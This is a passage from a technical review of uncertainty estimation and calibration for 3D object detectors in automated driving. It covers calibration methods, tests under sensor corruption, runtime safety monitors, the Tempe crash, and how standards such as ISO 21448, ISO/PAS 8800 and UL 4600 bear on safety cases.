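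A von Mises distribution over heading has only one peak, so it fits poorly when a detector cannot tell the front of a car from the back. The car may point towards 0 or 180 degrees, but a distribution wide enough to cover both also gives probability to 90 degrees. Averaging several predicted headings can likewise produce a direction between the two. *LiDAR-MIMO* therefore takes the heading from the highest-scoring box in each group instead of averaging.

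### Early studies of lidar detectors

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, trained a lidar vehicle detector on KITTI. The detector predicted a variance for each coordinate of the box's eight corners, and 40 dropout passes through its last layers gave a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The learned variance had a correlation of 0.54 with distance and was lower for corners that faced the sensor than for hidden ones. It had little relation to box overlap (IoU), which is a weakness because the variance should match the size of the error, although IoU measures that error only roughly. The dropout variance had almost no correlation with distance (−0.03), but it fell as IoU improved. Dropout also often gave high class uncertainty to false positives and to large vehicles, which were rare in the training data.

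Predicting the variance raised the F1 score by 1–5%. With dropout, the system processed only 0.3 frames per second.

In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) checked whether a lidar detector's uncertainty estimates were calibrated. They added variance estimates to PIXOR, which uses a bird's-eye view, and trained it to detect cars in the KITTI dataset. Its scores were overconfident below 0.7 and underconfident above it. For most box values, wide intervals contained the true value too rarely and narrow ones too often. Late in training, the calibration error for position rose while the position error kept falling.

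Three methods of improving calibration were tested: isotonic regression, which corrected the predicted probabilities; temperature scaling, which divided each variance by a fitted number; and an extra training loss, which pushed each variance towards the squared error. The table gives the expected calibration error on held-out KITTI data, first for the confidence score and then averaged over the score and six box values.

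| Repair | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Calibration loss | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Calibration loss and isotonic regression | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Isotonic regression gave the lowest error of the three methods, but its output is no longer a normal distribution. Many trackers are based on the Kalman filter, which assumes a normal distribution, so Feng and colleagues preferred temperature scaling for variances that go to a tracker.

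The corrections fitted on KITTI also reduced error on nuScenes, which has different locations, weather and sensors. Temperature scaling lowered the average error from 0.218 to 0.126, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.120. Fitting isotonic regression on just 1% of the nuScenes data instead lowered it to 0.030.

These figures evaluate each box value separately, but the errors can be correlated. For cars straight ahead, errors in position and length had a correlation of 0.62, because the lidar located the near end well and the far end poorly. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 metres for the centre and 1 metre for the length. The standard deviation for the near end would be 0.71 metres if the errors were independent, but it is 0.44 metres with a correlation of 0.62. A planner that ignored the correlation would overestimate the uncertainty about the near end, which is the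 part of the car its own vehicle might hit.

*LiDAR-MIMO* reduced the time needed for sampling by training one network with two heads, each trained to detect objects in a different scan. At test time, both heads receive the same scan, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. With the lidar detector PointPillars, this took 45 ms per scan, compared with 36 ms for the plain detector, 100 ms for four dropout passes and 112 ms for four networks. On KITTI, all the sampling methods had a calibration error for boxes between 0.060 and 0.069, but KITTI contains only clear weather, so this similarity may not hold under shift. The two heads produced the lowest epistemic variance in the examples shown, perhaps because they share most of their network.

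### Calibration under corrupted sensor data

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections under a much wider range of conditions. It used the nuScenes dataset, which has six cameras, a lidar and ten object classes. One detector, PETR, uses the camera images, and the other has a similar design but uses lidar. The paper calls the lidar detector SECOND, after the part that processes the lidar points.

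*Query2Uncertainty* fitted the corrections on 40% of the clean validation data and tested on the other 60%. For shifted data it used MultiCorrupt, a benchmark with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three severities. Its supplement gives detailed results for the five kinds that apply to PETR and the six that apply to SECOND. The table gives D-ECE in percent, averaged over classes and over confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

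| Correction | PETR, clean | PETR, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, one curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, one curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic per class, with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that post-hoc methods perform close to the uncalibrated model under corruption. Their results fit this description for PETR with a single curve, but separate curves removed 43% of PETR's error on corrupted data and 69% of SECOND's. The remaining error was still more than twice the clean-data error for PETR and almost four times for SECOND, so a safety case could not use the clean-data figure for snow.

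Separate curves for each class also helped far more than feature density, the paper's main contribution. Part of their advantage comes from the measure, which weights all classes equally, whereas a single curve mostly fits the common ones.

Two train-time methods, TCD and Cal-DETR, did not reliably help even on clean data. PETR's error rose to 9.6% with TCD and 9.3% with Cal-DETR. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that TCD relies on IoU, which is often close to zero for small 3D boxes.

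### Making the correction depend on familiarity

An ordinary calibrator gives the same correction to every box with the same score and class. The density-aware version also considers how closely the object's features resemble those from training. Both detectors represent each possible object as a query, a list of 256 numbers from which the network predicts the class, box and variances. The method has five steps:

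1. Run the trained detector on its training data and store the queries that correctly matched an object.
2. For each class, fit a normalising flow to these queries. This is a reversible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, which makes it possible to calculate how common any query is.
3. For a new detection, calculate the query's log-density, combining the classes according to their frequency, and rescale it to between 0 and 1.
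4. Subtract the mean density of the calibration set and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, is negative for unfamiliar objects.
5. Use z to adjust the correction.

For temperature scaling, the last step replaces the temperature T with

T(z) = T · [1 + γ tanh(s·z)]

where s is a fitted number and γ limits the change. With γ = 0.2, the temperature can move by at most 20%. Suppose T = 1.5, s = −1 and a box has a logit of 2. If the object is typical (z = 0), the score is 0.79. If it is very unfamiliar, the temperature approaches 1.8 and the score falls only to 0.75. The limit prevents wild corrections, but it also means that the method cannot withdraw confidence from an object unlike anything in training.

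For isotonic regression, the method adds a multiple of z to the score before fitting the curve. With a weight of 0.05, a box scored 0.8 with z = −2 is calibrated like a typical box (z = 0) scored 0.7. The weights come from clean calibration data, so the method assumes that unfamiliarity and error are linked in fog as they are in clear conditions.

The per-corruption results in the supplement to *Query2Uncertainty* show that this assumption sometimes fails. The table compares the D-ECE of per-class isotonic regression with and without density.

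| Corruption | PETR, without | PETR, with | SECOND, without | SECOND, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Fewer lidar beams | – | – | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Fewer lidar points | – | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 11.0 | 9.3 |

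Density improved calibration most in darkness and with missing lidar beams, but worsened it in fog and motion blur for both detectors. The average gain is small because these larger improvements and declines partly cancel out.

The evidence for box variances is stronger. For SECOND on corrupted data, the miscalibration area for position was 6.4% without correction, 5.3% with per-class temperature scaling and 4.0% with density. For PETR, the figures were 5.1%, 3.8% and 3.5%. The exception was SECOND under spatial misalignment, where density raised the error from 7.6% to 8.9%, which is worse than no correction, possibly because a displaced point cloud can resemble the training data even though every position in it is wrong.

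Heading remained the hardest value to calibrate. With density, its miscalibration area on corrupted data was still 9.5% for PETR and 8.1% for SECOND. Confusion between an object's front and back could explain some of this, though Beemelmanns and colleagues did not test that.

The normalising flow takes 8.99 ms for a batch of 300 on an Nvidia A100, while a simpler estimator, a mixture of normal distributions, takes 0.58 ms. With the mixture, PETR's D-ECE on corrupted data was 7.43%, almost the same as the 7.45% of isotonic regression without density. The mixture still kept most of the gain for SECOND's position variances, with an error of 4.1%. A developer with a tight time limit could therefore use the mixture for variances and ordinary isotonic regression for scores.

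### Why dropout and ensembles did badly

Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested six dropout passes and ensembles of six networks. Neither improved PETR's D-ECE on clean data, and the ensemble lowered its mAP from 38.3 to 33.2. The miscalibration area for position was 29% for the ensemble and 36% for dropout, compared with 4.4% for the uncorrected learned variance.

They blame the step that groups boxes from different passes. Traffic cones and barriers in nuScenes often stand close together, and the clustering algorithm merged neighbouring objects. Changing its settings or doubling the number of passes did not solve the problem. KITTI, where *LiDAR-MIMO* got better results with sampling, has only three classes and less crowded scenes.

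Merging probably explains the loss of accuracy, but it does not fully explain the poor uncertainty estimates. Combining detections of two neighbouring cones should make the spread too large, whereas the supplement describes these methods as mainly overconfident. The variances also came only from the spread between passes, which is another likely cause. The usual ensemble formula adds the average learned variance, as *LiDAR-MIMO* did in its comparison. The poor result is therefore good evidence against this way of sampling in crowded scenes, but weaker evidence against ensembles in general.

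### From Boston to Singapore

Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained and calibrated PETR on the Boston scenes of nuScenes and tested it on the Singapore scenes. D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with per-class isotonic regression and 3.6% with density. Density helped much more here than under corruption, perhaps because unfamiliar features are a better guide to errors when the objects themselves differ than when fog or blur changes the whole image.

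Box variances improved less. The miscalibration area for position fell from 10.1% to 8.6% with temperature scaling and to 8.4% with density. The paper suggests that geometry changes little between cities, but 10.1% is about twice the uncorrected figure for corrupted data. The Boston model had less training data, which may account for some of the difference. The test covers one detector and one pair of cities, with the same sensors in both.

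### Uncertainty for places without a box

Some 3D detectors divide the ground into cells and estimate whether each cell contains an object's centre, including cells where they report no box. In *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*, Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had the network output evidence for an object, α, and against it, β, for each cell and class. The probability is α/(α + β) and the uncertainty is 1/(α + β). For example, α = 2 and β = 18 give a probability of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while α = 20 and β = 180 give the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.005.

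The detector would report no object in either cell, but the first is worth checking. Durasov and colleagues used the map to find regions with missed objects and improved on other uncertainty methods by 5%. The gain was 8% for recognising unfamiliar scenes and 7% for finding poor boxes. These tests measure how well the uncertainty scores rank cases, not whether they are calibrated. *Uncertainty Guided Data Curation* (2026) reports that developers can add evidential outputs by fine-tuning a small part of a detector, with almost no change in accuracy.

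### Trackers and shared perception

Zhong and colleagues fed predicted variances to a Kalman filter that tracked cars in KITTI. The table compares the results with those from constant variances. An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one car with another.

| Variance given to the tracker | Average precision | Identity switches | Cars mostly lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, set to 1 | 13.0% | 39,517 | 38.9% |
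| Constant, median of the predictions | 29.4% | 41,138 | 27.8% |
| Predicted for each box, default training | 29.1% | 23,309 | 52.8% |
| Predicted for each box, variance losses only | 42.3% | 35,937 | 30.6% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that predicted variances improve tracking by a large margin, but a well-chosen constant variance alone more than doubled average precision. Compared with that constant, the default detector caused 43% fewer identity switches but lost far more cars. The version with the best tracking precision was less accurate at detection than the default. The study did not measure calibration, so the results do not show whether better-calibrated variances caused the gains.

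Vehicles can also share what they sense, and the receiver must then decide how much to trust each sender. Many systems use the detector's confidence for this, so one vehicle's confident false alarm can dominate the result. *UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates uncertainty by training a network to predict how sparse the lidar points are in each cell of a grid on the ground. If two vehicles have uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.8 for a cell, their features get weights of about 0.8 and 0.2.

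On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded by vehicles and roadside sensors, average precision at an IoU of 0.7 rose from 56.5% to 61.1% when this map replaced confidence in the same system. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. Point density also depends only on what the sensor received, so it doesn't measure what the detector has learned to recognise.

Other systems exchange lists of objects instead of features. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues, 2026) simulated these lists as messages built from the ground-truth boxes in nuScenes, then added position errors and removed some objects. Detectors trained on perfect messages relied on them too heavily and became fragile when messages were wrong or missing. Training on noisy messages with a confidence value made the detectors more robust, even when noise was severe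 and few vehicles sent messages.

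## Simulation studies and records from operation

As a safeguard, a vehicle can monitor its detector's uncertainty estimates while driving and slow down, hand over to a person or rely on another sensor when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Most tests of this idea use simulators or image datasets, because correct labels to compare the detections with are rarely available for real traffic.

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, compare a monitor that reacts when an uncertainty value crosses a threshold with the checks used for random hardware faults. The developer lists the faults that matter, such as missing a pedestrian or mistaking one for a car, then designs a way to detect each fault and a reaction. The main measure is diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the monitor catches. Aravantinos and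 Schlicht find this approach more promising than testing whether the uncertainty values are realistic, because the reaction depends only on whether a value crosses the threshold.

A monitor that relies on box-level uncertainty cannot flag missed objects, because they have no box. Suppose a detector makes 20 errors, of which 10 are false alarms and 10 are missed pedestrians. If the monitor flags 8 of the false alarms, it covers 80% of the errors among reported boxes but only 40% of all errors, and none of the missed pedestrians.

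### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, measured how rejecting uncertain predictions affects error and accuracy in image classification. Their remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate are the shares of all images on which the network is certain and, respectively, wrong or right. All other images trigger the fallback. A network that was never certain would have no remaining error, but a vehicle relying on it would always be in fallback mode.

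On CIFAR-10, a higher threshold could reduce the share of images that were accepted but misclassified from almost 12% to 2%, with 75% accepted and classified correctly. The fallback would handle the other 23%, and 2.6% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off on all three datasets: CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The softmax score did surprisingly well on the traffic signs with a small network, but it was much less useful on CIFAR-10 with a deeper one. These tests used whole images from familiar sources, so they did not cover missed objects or dataset shift. The self-aware detection benchmark did test rejection on unfamiliar images, but only for whole images.

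*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) computed uncertainty while a simulated car was driving, and so related it to the car's behaviour. Ensembles detected most misbehaviours without false alarms, even with few networks. A test without false alarms does not prove that they are rare. If a test ran for ten hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per hour, at 95% confidence.

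### Choosing a safer value

A vehicle can sometimes replace an uncertain estimate with a more cautious one instead of rejecting it. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes two basic designs. An uncertainty supervisor switches to a worst-case value when the uncertainty exceeds a limit. A safety margin selector receives the distribution of possible values and picks one just cautious enough to meet the limit. In the adaptive version of each design, the limit depends on the situation, such as whether a driver is supervising.

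In the simulation, one vehicle follows another at 60–80 km/h. The safe gap depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, and therefore on the friction of the road under it. The table gives the average gap required with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| Treatment of the friction estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m |
| Same uncertainty in all conditions | 13.7 m |
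| Supervisor, fixed limit | 12.6 m |
| Supervisor, adaptive limit | 12.3 m |
| Margin selector, fixed limit | 10.6 m |
| Margin selector, adaptive limit | 10.4 m |

These gains assume that the stated distribution of friction is correct. The strictest limit allowed a one-in-a-million chance of underestimating friction, which requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations if the distribution is normal. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than stated, the same margin fails about 37 times in a million. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 3 million independent examples without a failure.

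Both designs also need a value that they can replace with a worst case. This works for friction, whose worst case is known, but not for a missed pedestrian, because the list of detections has no entry to overwrite. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that the argument can become circular, because a quantity that comes from perception can be assured only if the perception is already assured.

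*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) directly tests how miscalibration affects a planner. A small simulated robot travels 36 metres among pedestrians, using uncertainty estimates with known errors added deliberately. This separates the planner's response from the faults of any particular detector, but it cannot measure how large those faults are on the road.

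### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates a network's error rate from outside the network, using conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE in Germany developed the approach. A decision tree sorts labelled examples into groups with similar error rates, such as distant pedestrians in heavy rain. Each group gets an upper limit on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 3.4% for a group with no errors in 200 independent examples and 0.7% for one with no errors in 1,000. A separate check, such as one using GPS, estimates whether the vehicle is outside its intended area of use.

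Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, applied wrappers to pedestrian detection with YOLOv3 in the driving simulator CARLA. The decision tree used the weather and each pedestrian's distance and occlusion. Because the simulator recorded where every pedestrian was, the study counted missed pedestrians as errors.

The wrapper had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.203 for a forecast that gives every case the average error rate. Only 0.0007 of the wrapper's score came from miscalibration. A random forest had a slightly better score of 0.119, but 0.113 of it came from miscalibration, and more than half of that miscalibration was overconfidence. A developer who compared only the total scores would choose the random forest, even though its overconfidence makes it more dangerous.

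Wrappers can partly account for missed objects by warning that a detector often misses pedestrians in certain conditions. But a car cannot measure the distance or occlusion of a pedestrian it has not detected. It could estimate the chance of missing a pedestrian who might be 20 metres ahead in the current rain, and choose its speed accordingly. The low calibration error also comes from a favourable test, because the calibration and test data used the same simulator and the same ten years of German weather records.

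### Combining frames over time

Several frames of the same object carry more information than one, but prediction errors across those frames are not independent. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) combined predictions across series of ten traffic-sign images with added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. A majority vote over the frames so far lowered the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, and to 3.7% by the tenth frame.

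One way to estimate the uncertainty of the vote is to multiply the uncertainties of the frames. Three frames with an uncertainty of 10% each would give 0.1%, which is far too low if the same dirt on the lens affects all three. In the tests, multiplication gave a Brier score of 0.049, of which 0.0056 came from overconfidence. A wrapper that also used the agreement between frames scored 0.036, with no measured overconfidence.

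Trackers can have the same problem. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) describes a system that looks for obstacles on a runway before an aircraft lands. One version of its tracker converts each confidence score c into a likelihood ratio, c/(1 − c). If a tracker multiplies these ratios, three detections scored 0.9 raise the odds of an obstacle from 1 to 1 to 729 to 1, even if all three detections are of the same shadow.

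### Automated valet parking

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine driving conditions with a neural network's uncertainty. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and trace its possible causes. They then enter the relevant conditions, including fog, lighting and speed, into a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of connected events depend on one another. The model also includes the completeness of the training data and the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. During a drive, current measurements update the confidence that object detection is working safely.

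The study demonstrates this in CARLA but does not compare the confidence values with how often the detector failed. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities. A decision tree can use simulated drives to refine the limits of the permitted conditions, but a person must check the resulting rules, as the published ones show. At 60 km/h in dry weather, a car can satisfy both a rule that permits the drive and one that forbids it. In heavy rain, two other rules permit driving when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbid it when visibility is better, if they measure fog in metres of visibility as the paper's definitions do.

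### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a specific claim in a safety case. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. The safety standard UL 4600 introduced the term for autonomous vehicles. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and driver interventions, record failures after they happen. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give earlier warning.

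Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, used an indicator for a construction-cone detector in CARLA. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The method adds 2 to the total count and converts the results into belief (2,334/2,442 = 0.956), disbelief (106/2,442 = 0.043) and uncertainty (2/2,442 = 0.001) about the claim that the detector performs well enough. The researchers then increased the uncertainty to allow for possible flaws in the test data.

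In operation, the indicator examines ten frames at a time. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Adding nine good frames and one violation to the original counts would leave the belief at 0.956. Herd and colleagues want violations to have an immediate effect, so a second step moves some of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. One violation in ten frames gives that evidence a weight of 1/12. If one-twelfth of the belief moves to disbelief, the belief falls to 0.88.

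The result is closer to an alarm level than to an estimate of recall. If every set of ten frames contained one violation and each violation moved 1/12 of the belief, the belief would eventually approach zero, even though 90% of frames met the limit. In the simulated drives, belief fell when the detector missed cones, probably because the cones hid one another, and it recovered slowly afterwards.

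The indicator can count missed cones only because the simulator supplies their true positions. On the road, the developer would need to get these positions from another source, such as later and closer views of the same cones. The indicator also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on a motorway without cones would increase confidence in the cone detector. The method assumes that separate sets of frames are independent, which is unlikely within one stretch of roadworks.

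### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019), the vehicle's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

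The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The Board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Repeated changes of class could have triggered a fallback. When the software switched to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact, the vehicle was about 50 metres away and travelling at roughly 70 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in about 38 metres. But the Board's timeline lists classes and predicted paths, not confidence scores, so it does not show whether a confidence threshold would have worked. It also does not show how often the class changed for harmless objects, so it cannot be used to estimate how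 often a fallback triggered by class changes would have braked unnecessarily.

### What field records can show

A crash investigation can establish that a kind of failure occurs but cannot measure calibration, because incident records mostly contain cases that went wrong. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 detections scored 0.9, and 9,000 are correct. If the incident records include 50 incorrect detections and 10 correct ones from this group, the detector appears to be right only 17% of the time at that score.

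To measure calibration in the field, an operator would need to label a random sample of frames, including objects that the detector missed, and keep the scores from the software version in use. Measuring precision at a score of 0.9 to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,500 independent detections for each combination of weather and light that the safety case treats separately.

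None of the studies above includes such data from an operator's fleet, so they cannot show how well calibrated deployed detectors are. Crash rates and driver interventions cannot show this either, because they measure the whole vehicle. A low crash rate could result from well-calibrated scores, other sensors, or a planner that drives cautiously regardless of the scores.

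## Whether a safety case can credit uncertainty estimates

A developer usually has to argue in a safety case that a vehicle is safe before any fleet has recorded how its detector performs. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument links the two. A safety case credits an uncertainty estimate when one of its claims depends on it, for example a claim that the car slows down whenever the detector is unsure. The main standards leave room for this, but the developer has to choose and justify the numbers.

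### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers faults such as a broken chip or a software bug. A detector can miss a pedestrian without any fault, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as built but not well enough. In its model, a triggering condition such as fog exposes a weakness in the detector and leads to a wrong output. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, summarise two of the standard's clauses. Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires field monitoring to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks.

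ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too much for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so it offers principles for building an argument for each project. One clause covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and others cover thresholds, field data and regular re-evaluation of the argument. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, which could include a network that monitors a detector. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements partly from weaknesses found during operation.

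ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. Without this breakdown, a developer has no target to measure an uncertainty monitor against.

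UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. Its publisher, UL, states that it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), a draft version required developers to report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections for perception, and allowed them to add "other relevant metrics". Under that wording, developers could report calibration error in addition to the miss rate, but not instead of it.

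UL 4600 also makes safety performance indicators (SPIs) compulsory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes additional "meta-SPIs" to check that the indicators themselves perform as expected. For example, if tests suggest that an uncertainty monitor should raise five alarms per 1,000 km but it raises none in 10,000 km, the monitor may have failed, even though the lack of alarms looks like good news.

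AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine learning component, has six stages. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain that the last stage includes online monitoring, which compares the component's performance with its safety requirements while the system runs. If the component falls short, the wider system must recover, for example by switching to another component. A car has no correct labels while driving, so a monitor for missed objects needs a substitute, such as an uncertainty estimate. The developer then has to show that the estimate rises when the detector misses something.

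More specific guidance may follow, since the British standards body BSI lists a project to define terms for uncertainty quantification in AI and describe selected approaches.

### Unreliable confidence as a safety concern

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch, 2020) lists nine safety concerns about neural networks, including "unreliable confidence information". Reliable confidence information would make the usual fallbacks possible, such as handing control to the driver. But a common type of network can produce arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from its training data, so a high score does not show that an input resembles that data.

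Willers and colleagues call confidence information "a vital enabler of a safety argument" and list reliable confidence as a partial remedy for five of the nine concerns, including changes in the world over time and rare critical situations. They say it is an open question how to tell whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for automated driving. Expected calibration error is one candidate, but it depends heavily on the number of bins.

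Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen concerns and renamed this one "uncertainty quantification challenges". They mainly add that a network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so it can fail on unfamiliar images just as the detection can. They also note that networks lose calibration under shift and that the softmax covers only a fixed set of classes. Some uncertainty may be impossible to quantify even at the level of the whole system.

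Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, make uncertainty part of the safety requirement. They treat perception as measurement. Engineers who measure a length state how far off the result could reasonably be, because they never know the true value exactly. Similarly, a requirement for pedestrian detection would specify a range, a time limit and a bound on uncertainty for each driving situation. The bound could be tight for detecting a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and looser for detecting minor road roughness, which affects only comfort.

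This "perceptual uncertainty" is broader than a detector's score. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven factors that influence it:

- how clearly people have defined the concept, such as "pedestrian"
- how well the development data cover the relevant situations
- how much a scene hides, through distance, occlusion or poor light
- the properties of the sensors
- labelling errors and disagreements
- what the model has learned
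- whether conditions in operation match those in training

Czarnecki and Salay suggest using the model's confidence as a run-time measure of only one factor, what the model has learned. A developer could therefore meet an uncertainty requirement with test results for a detector that outputs no scores, but low uncertainty reported by a detector would not be enough to meet it. Czarnecki and Salay leave the structure of the safety argument to future work.

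### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim may fail. The table lists what a developer would have to show for three uses of an uncertainty estimate.

| Use | Claim | Evidence needed | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | The monitor raises an alarm in time for at least 99% of dangerous errors | Several hundred independent dangerous errors, including missed objects, and the false alarm rate | Whatever causes the error also keeps the stated uncertainty low |
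| Input to planning or fusion | A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance in every permitted condition | Calibration at the operating threshold for each condition, size and distance, plus driving tests | One sensor becomes overconfident in conditions where another is right |
| Evidence of test coverage | The developer has found and tested the situations where the detector is weak | Error rates on random samples of low-uncertainty images as well as high-uncertainty ones | The detector is confidently wrong, so nobody selects those images |

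Calibration matters most for planning and fusion, because they use the scores in calculations. Suppose a camera detector scores a possible pedestrian 0.1 and a lidar detector scores it 0.8. If half of all such candidates are real and the detectors' errors are independent, the odds of 1/9 and 4 multiply to 4/9, a probability of 0.31. But if candidates that the camera scores 0.1 at night are real 40% of the time, the correct odds are 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, a probability of 0.73. A planner that brakes at 0.5 would fail to brake because the camera's score was too low.

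For test coverage, Willers and colleagues recommend examining uncertain predictions even when they are correct, because the network may have been right by chance. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it gives little information about the images that nobody examined. Suppose a developer labels the 1,000 most uncertain of 100,000 images and finds 200 errors. A random sample of 1,000 from the other 99,000 contains 5 errors, which suggests that those 99,000 contain about 495 and that the search found only about 29% of all errors. Without the random sample, the developer might have concluded that the search had found most of them.

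The safeguard claim can offer the largest reduction in risk, and it needs the most evidence. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for arguing about safety monitors.

### The arithmetic of a safeguard

The developer first has to define which errors are dangerous. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, which almost certainly does not matter. Missing someone for a single frame may not matter either, because a tracker can fill the gap. The developer might therefore define a dangerous error as failing to detect a pedestrian within stopping distance for several frames in a row.

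If the fallback always works, the remaining risk is

residual rate = rate of dangerous errors × P(monitor silent | dangerous error)

Suppose a detector makes one dangerous error per 100 hours of driving. If the monitor misses 1% of these errors, one goes unflagged every 10,000 hours, or every 500 hours if it misses 20%.

To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors, the developer collects such errors and counts how many the monitor flags. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of flagging all n independent errors would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Flagging all 299 therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 473 errors in total.

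At one error per 100 hours, collecting 299 errors takes about 30,000 hours of ordinary driving. The same 30,000 hours without an unflagged error would show directly that the residual rate is below one per 10,000 hours. Splitting the risk into two factors therefore saves no driving unless the developer can find errors faster, for example by testing in bad weather or in a simulator. Errors found this way must resemble those in normal use. If most come from simulated rain and the monitor works better there than in normal use, the measured chance that it fails to flag an error will be too low.

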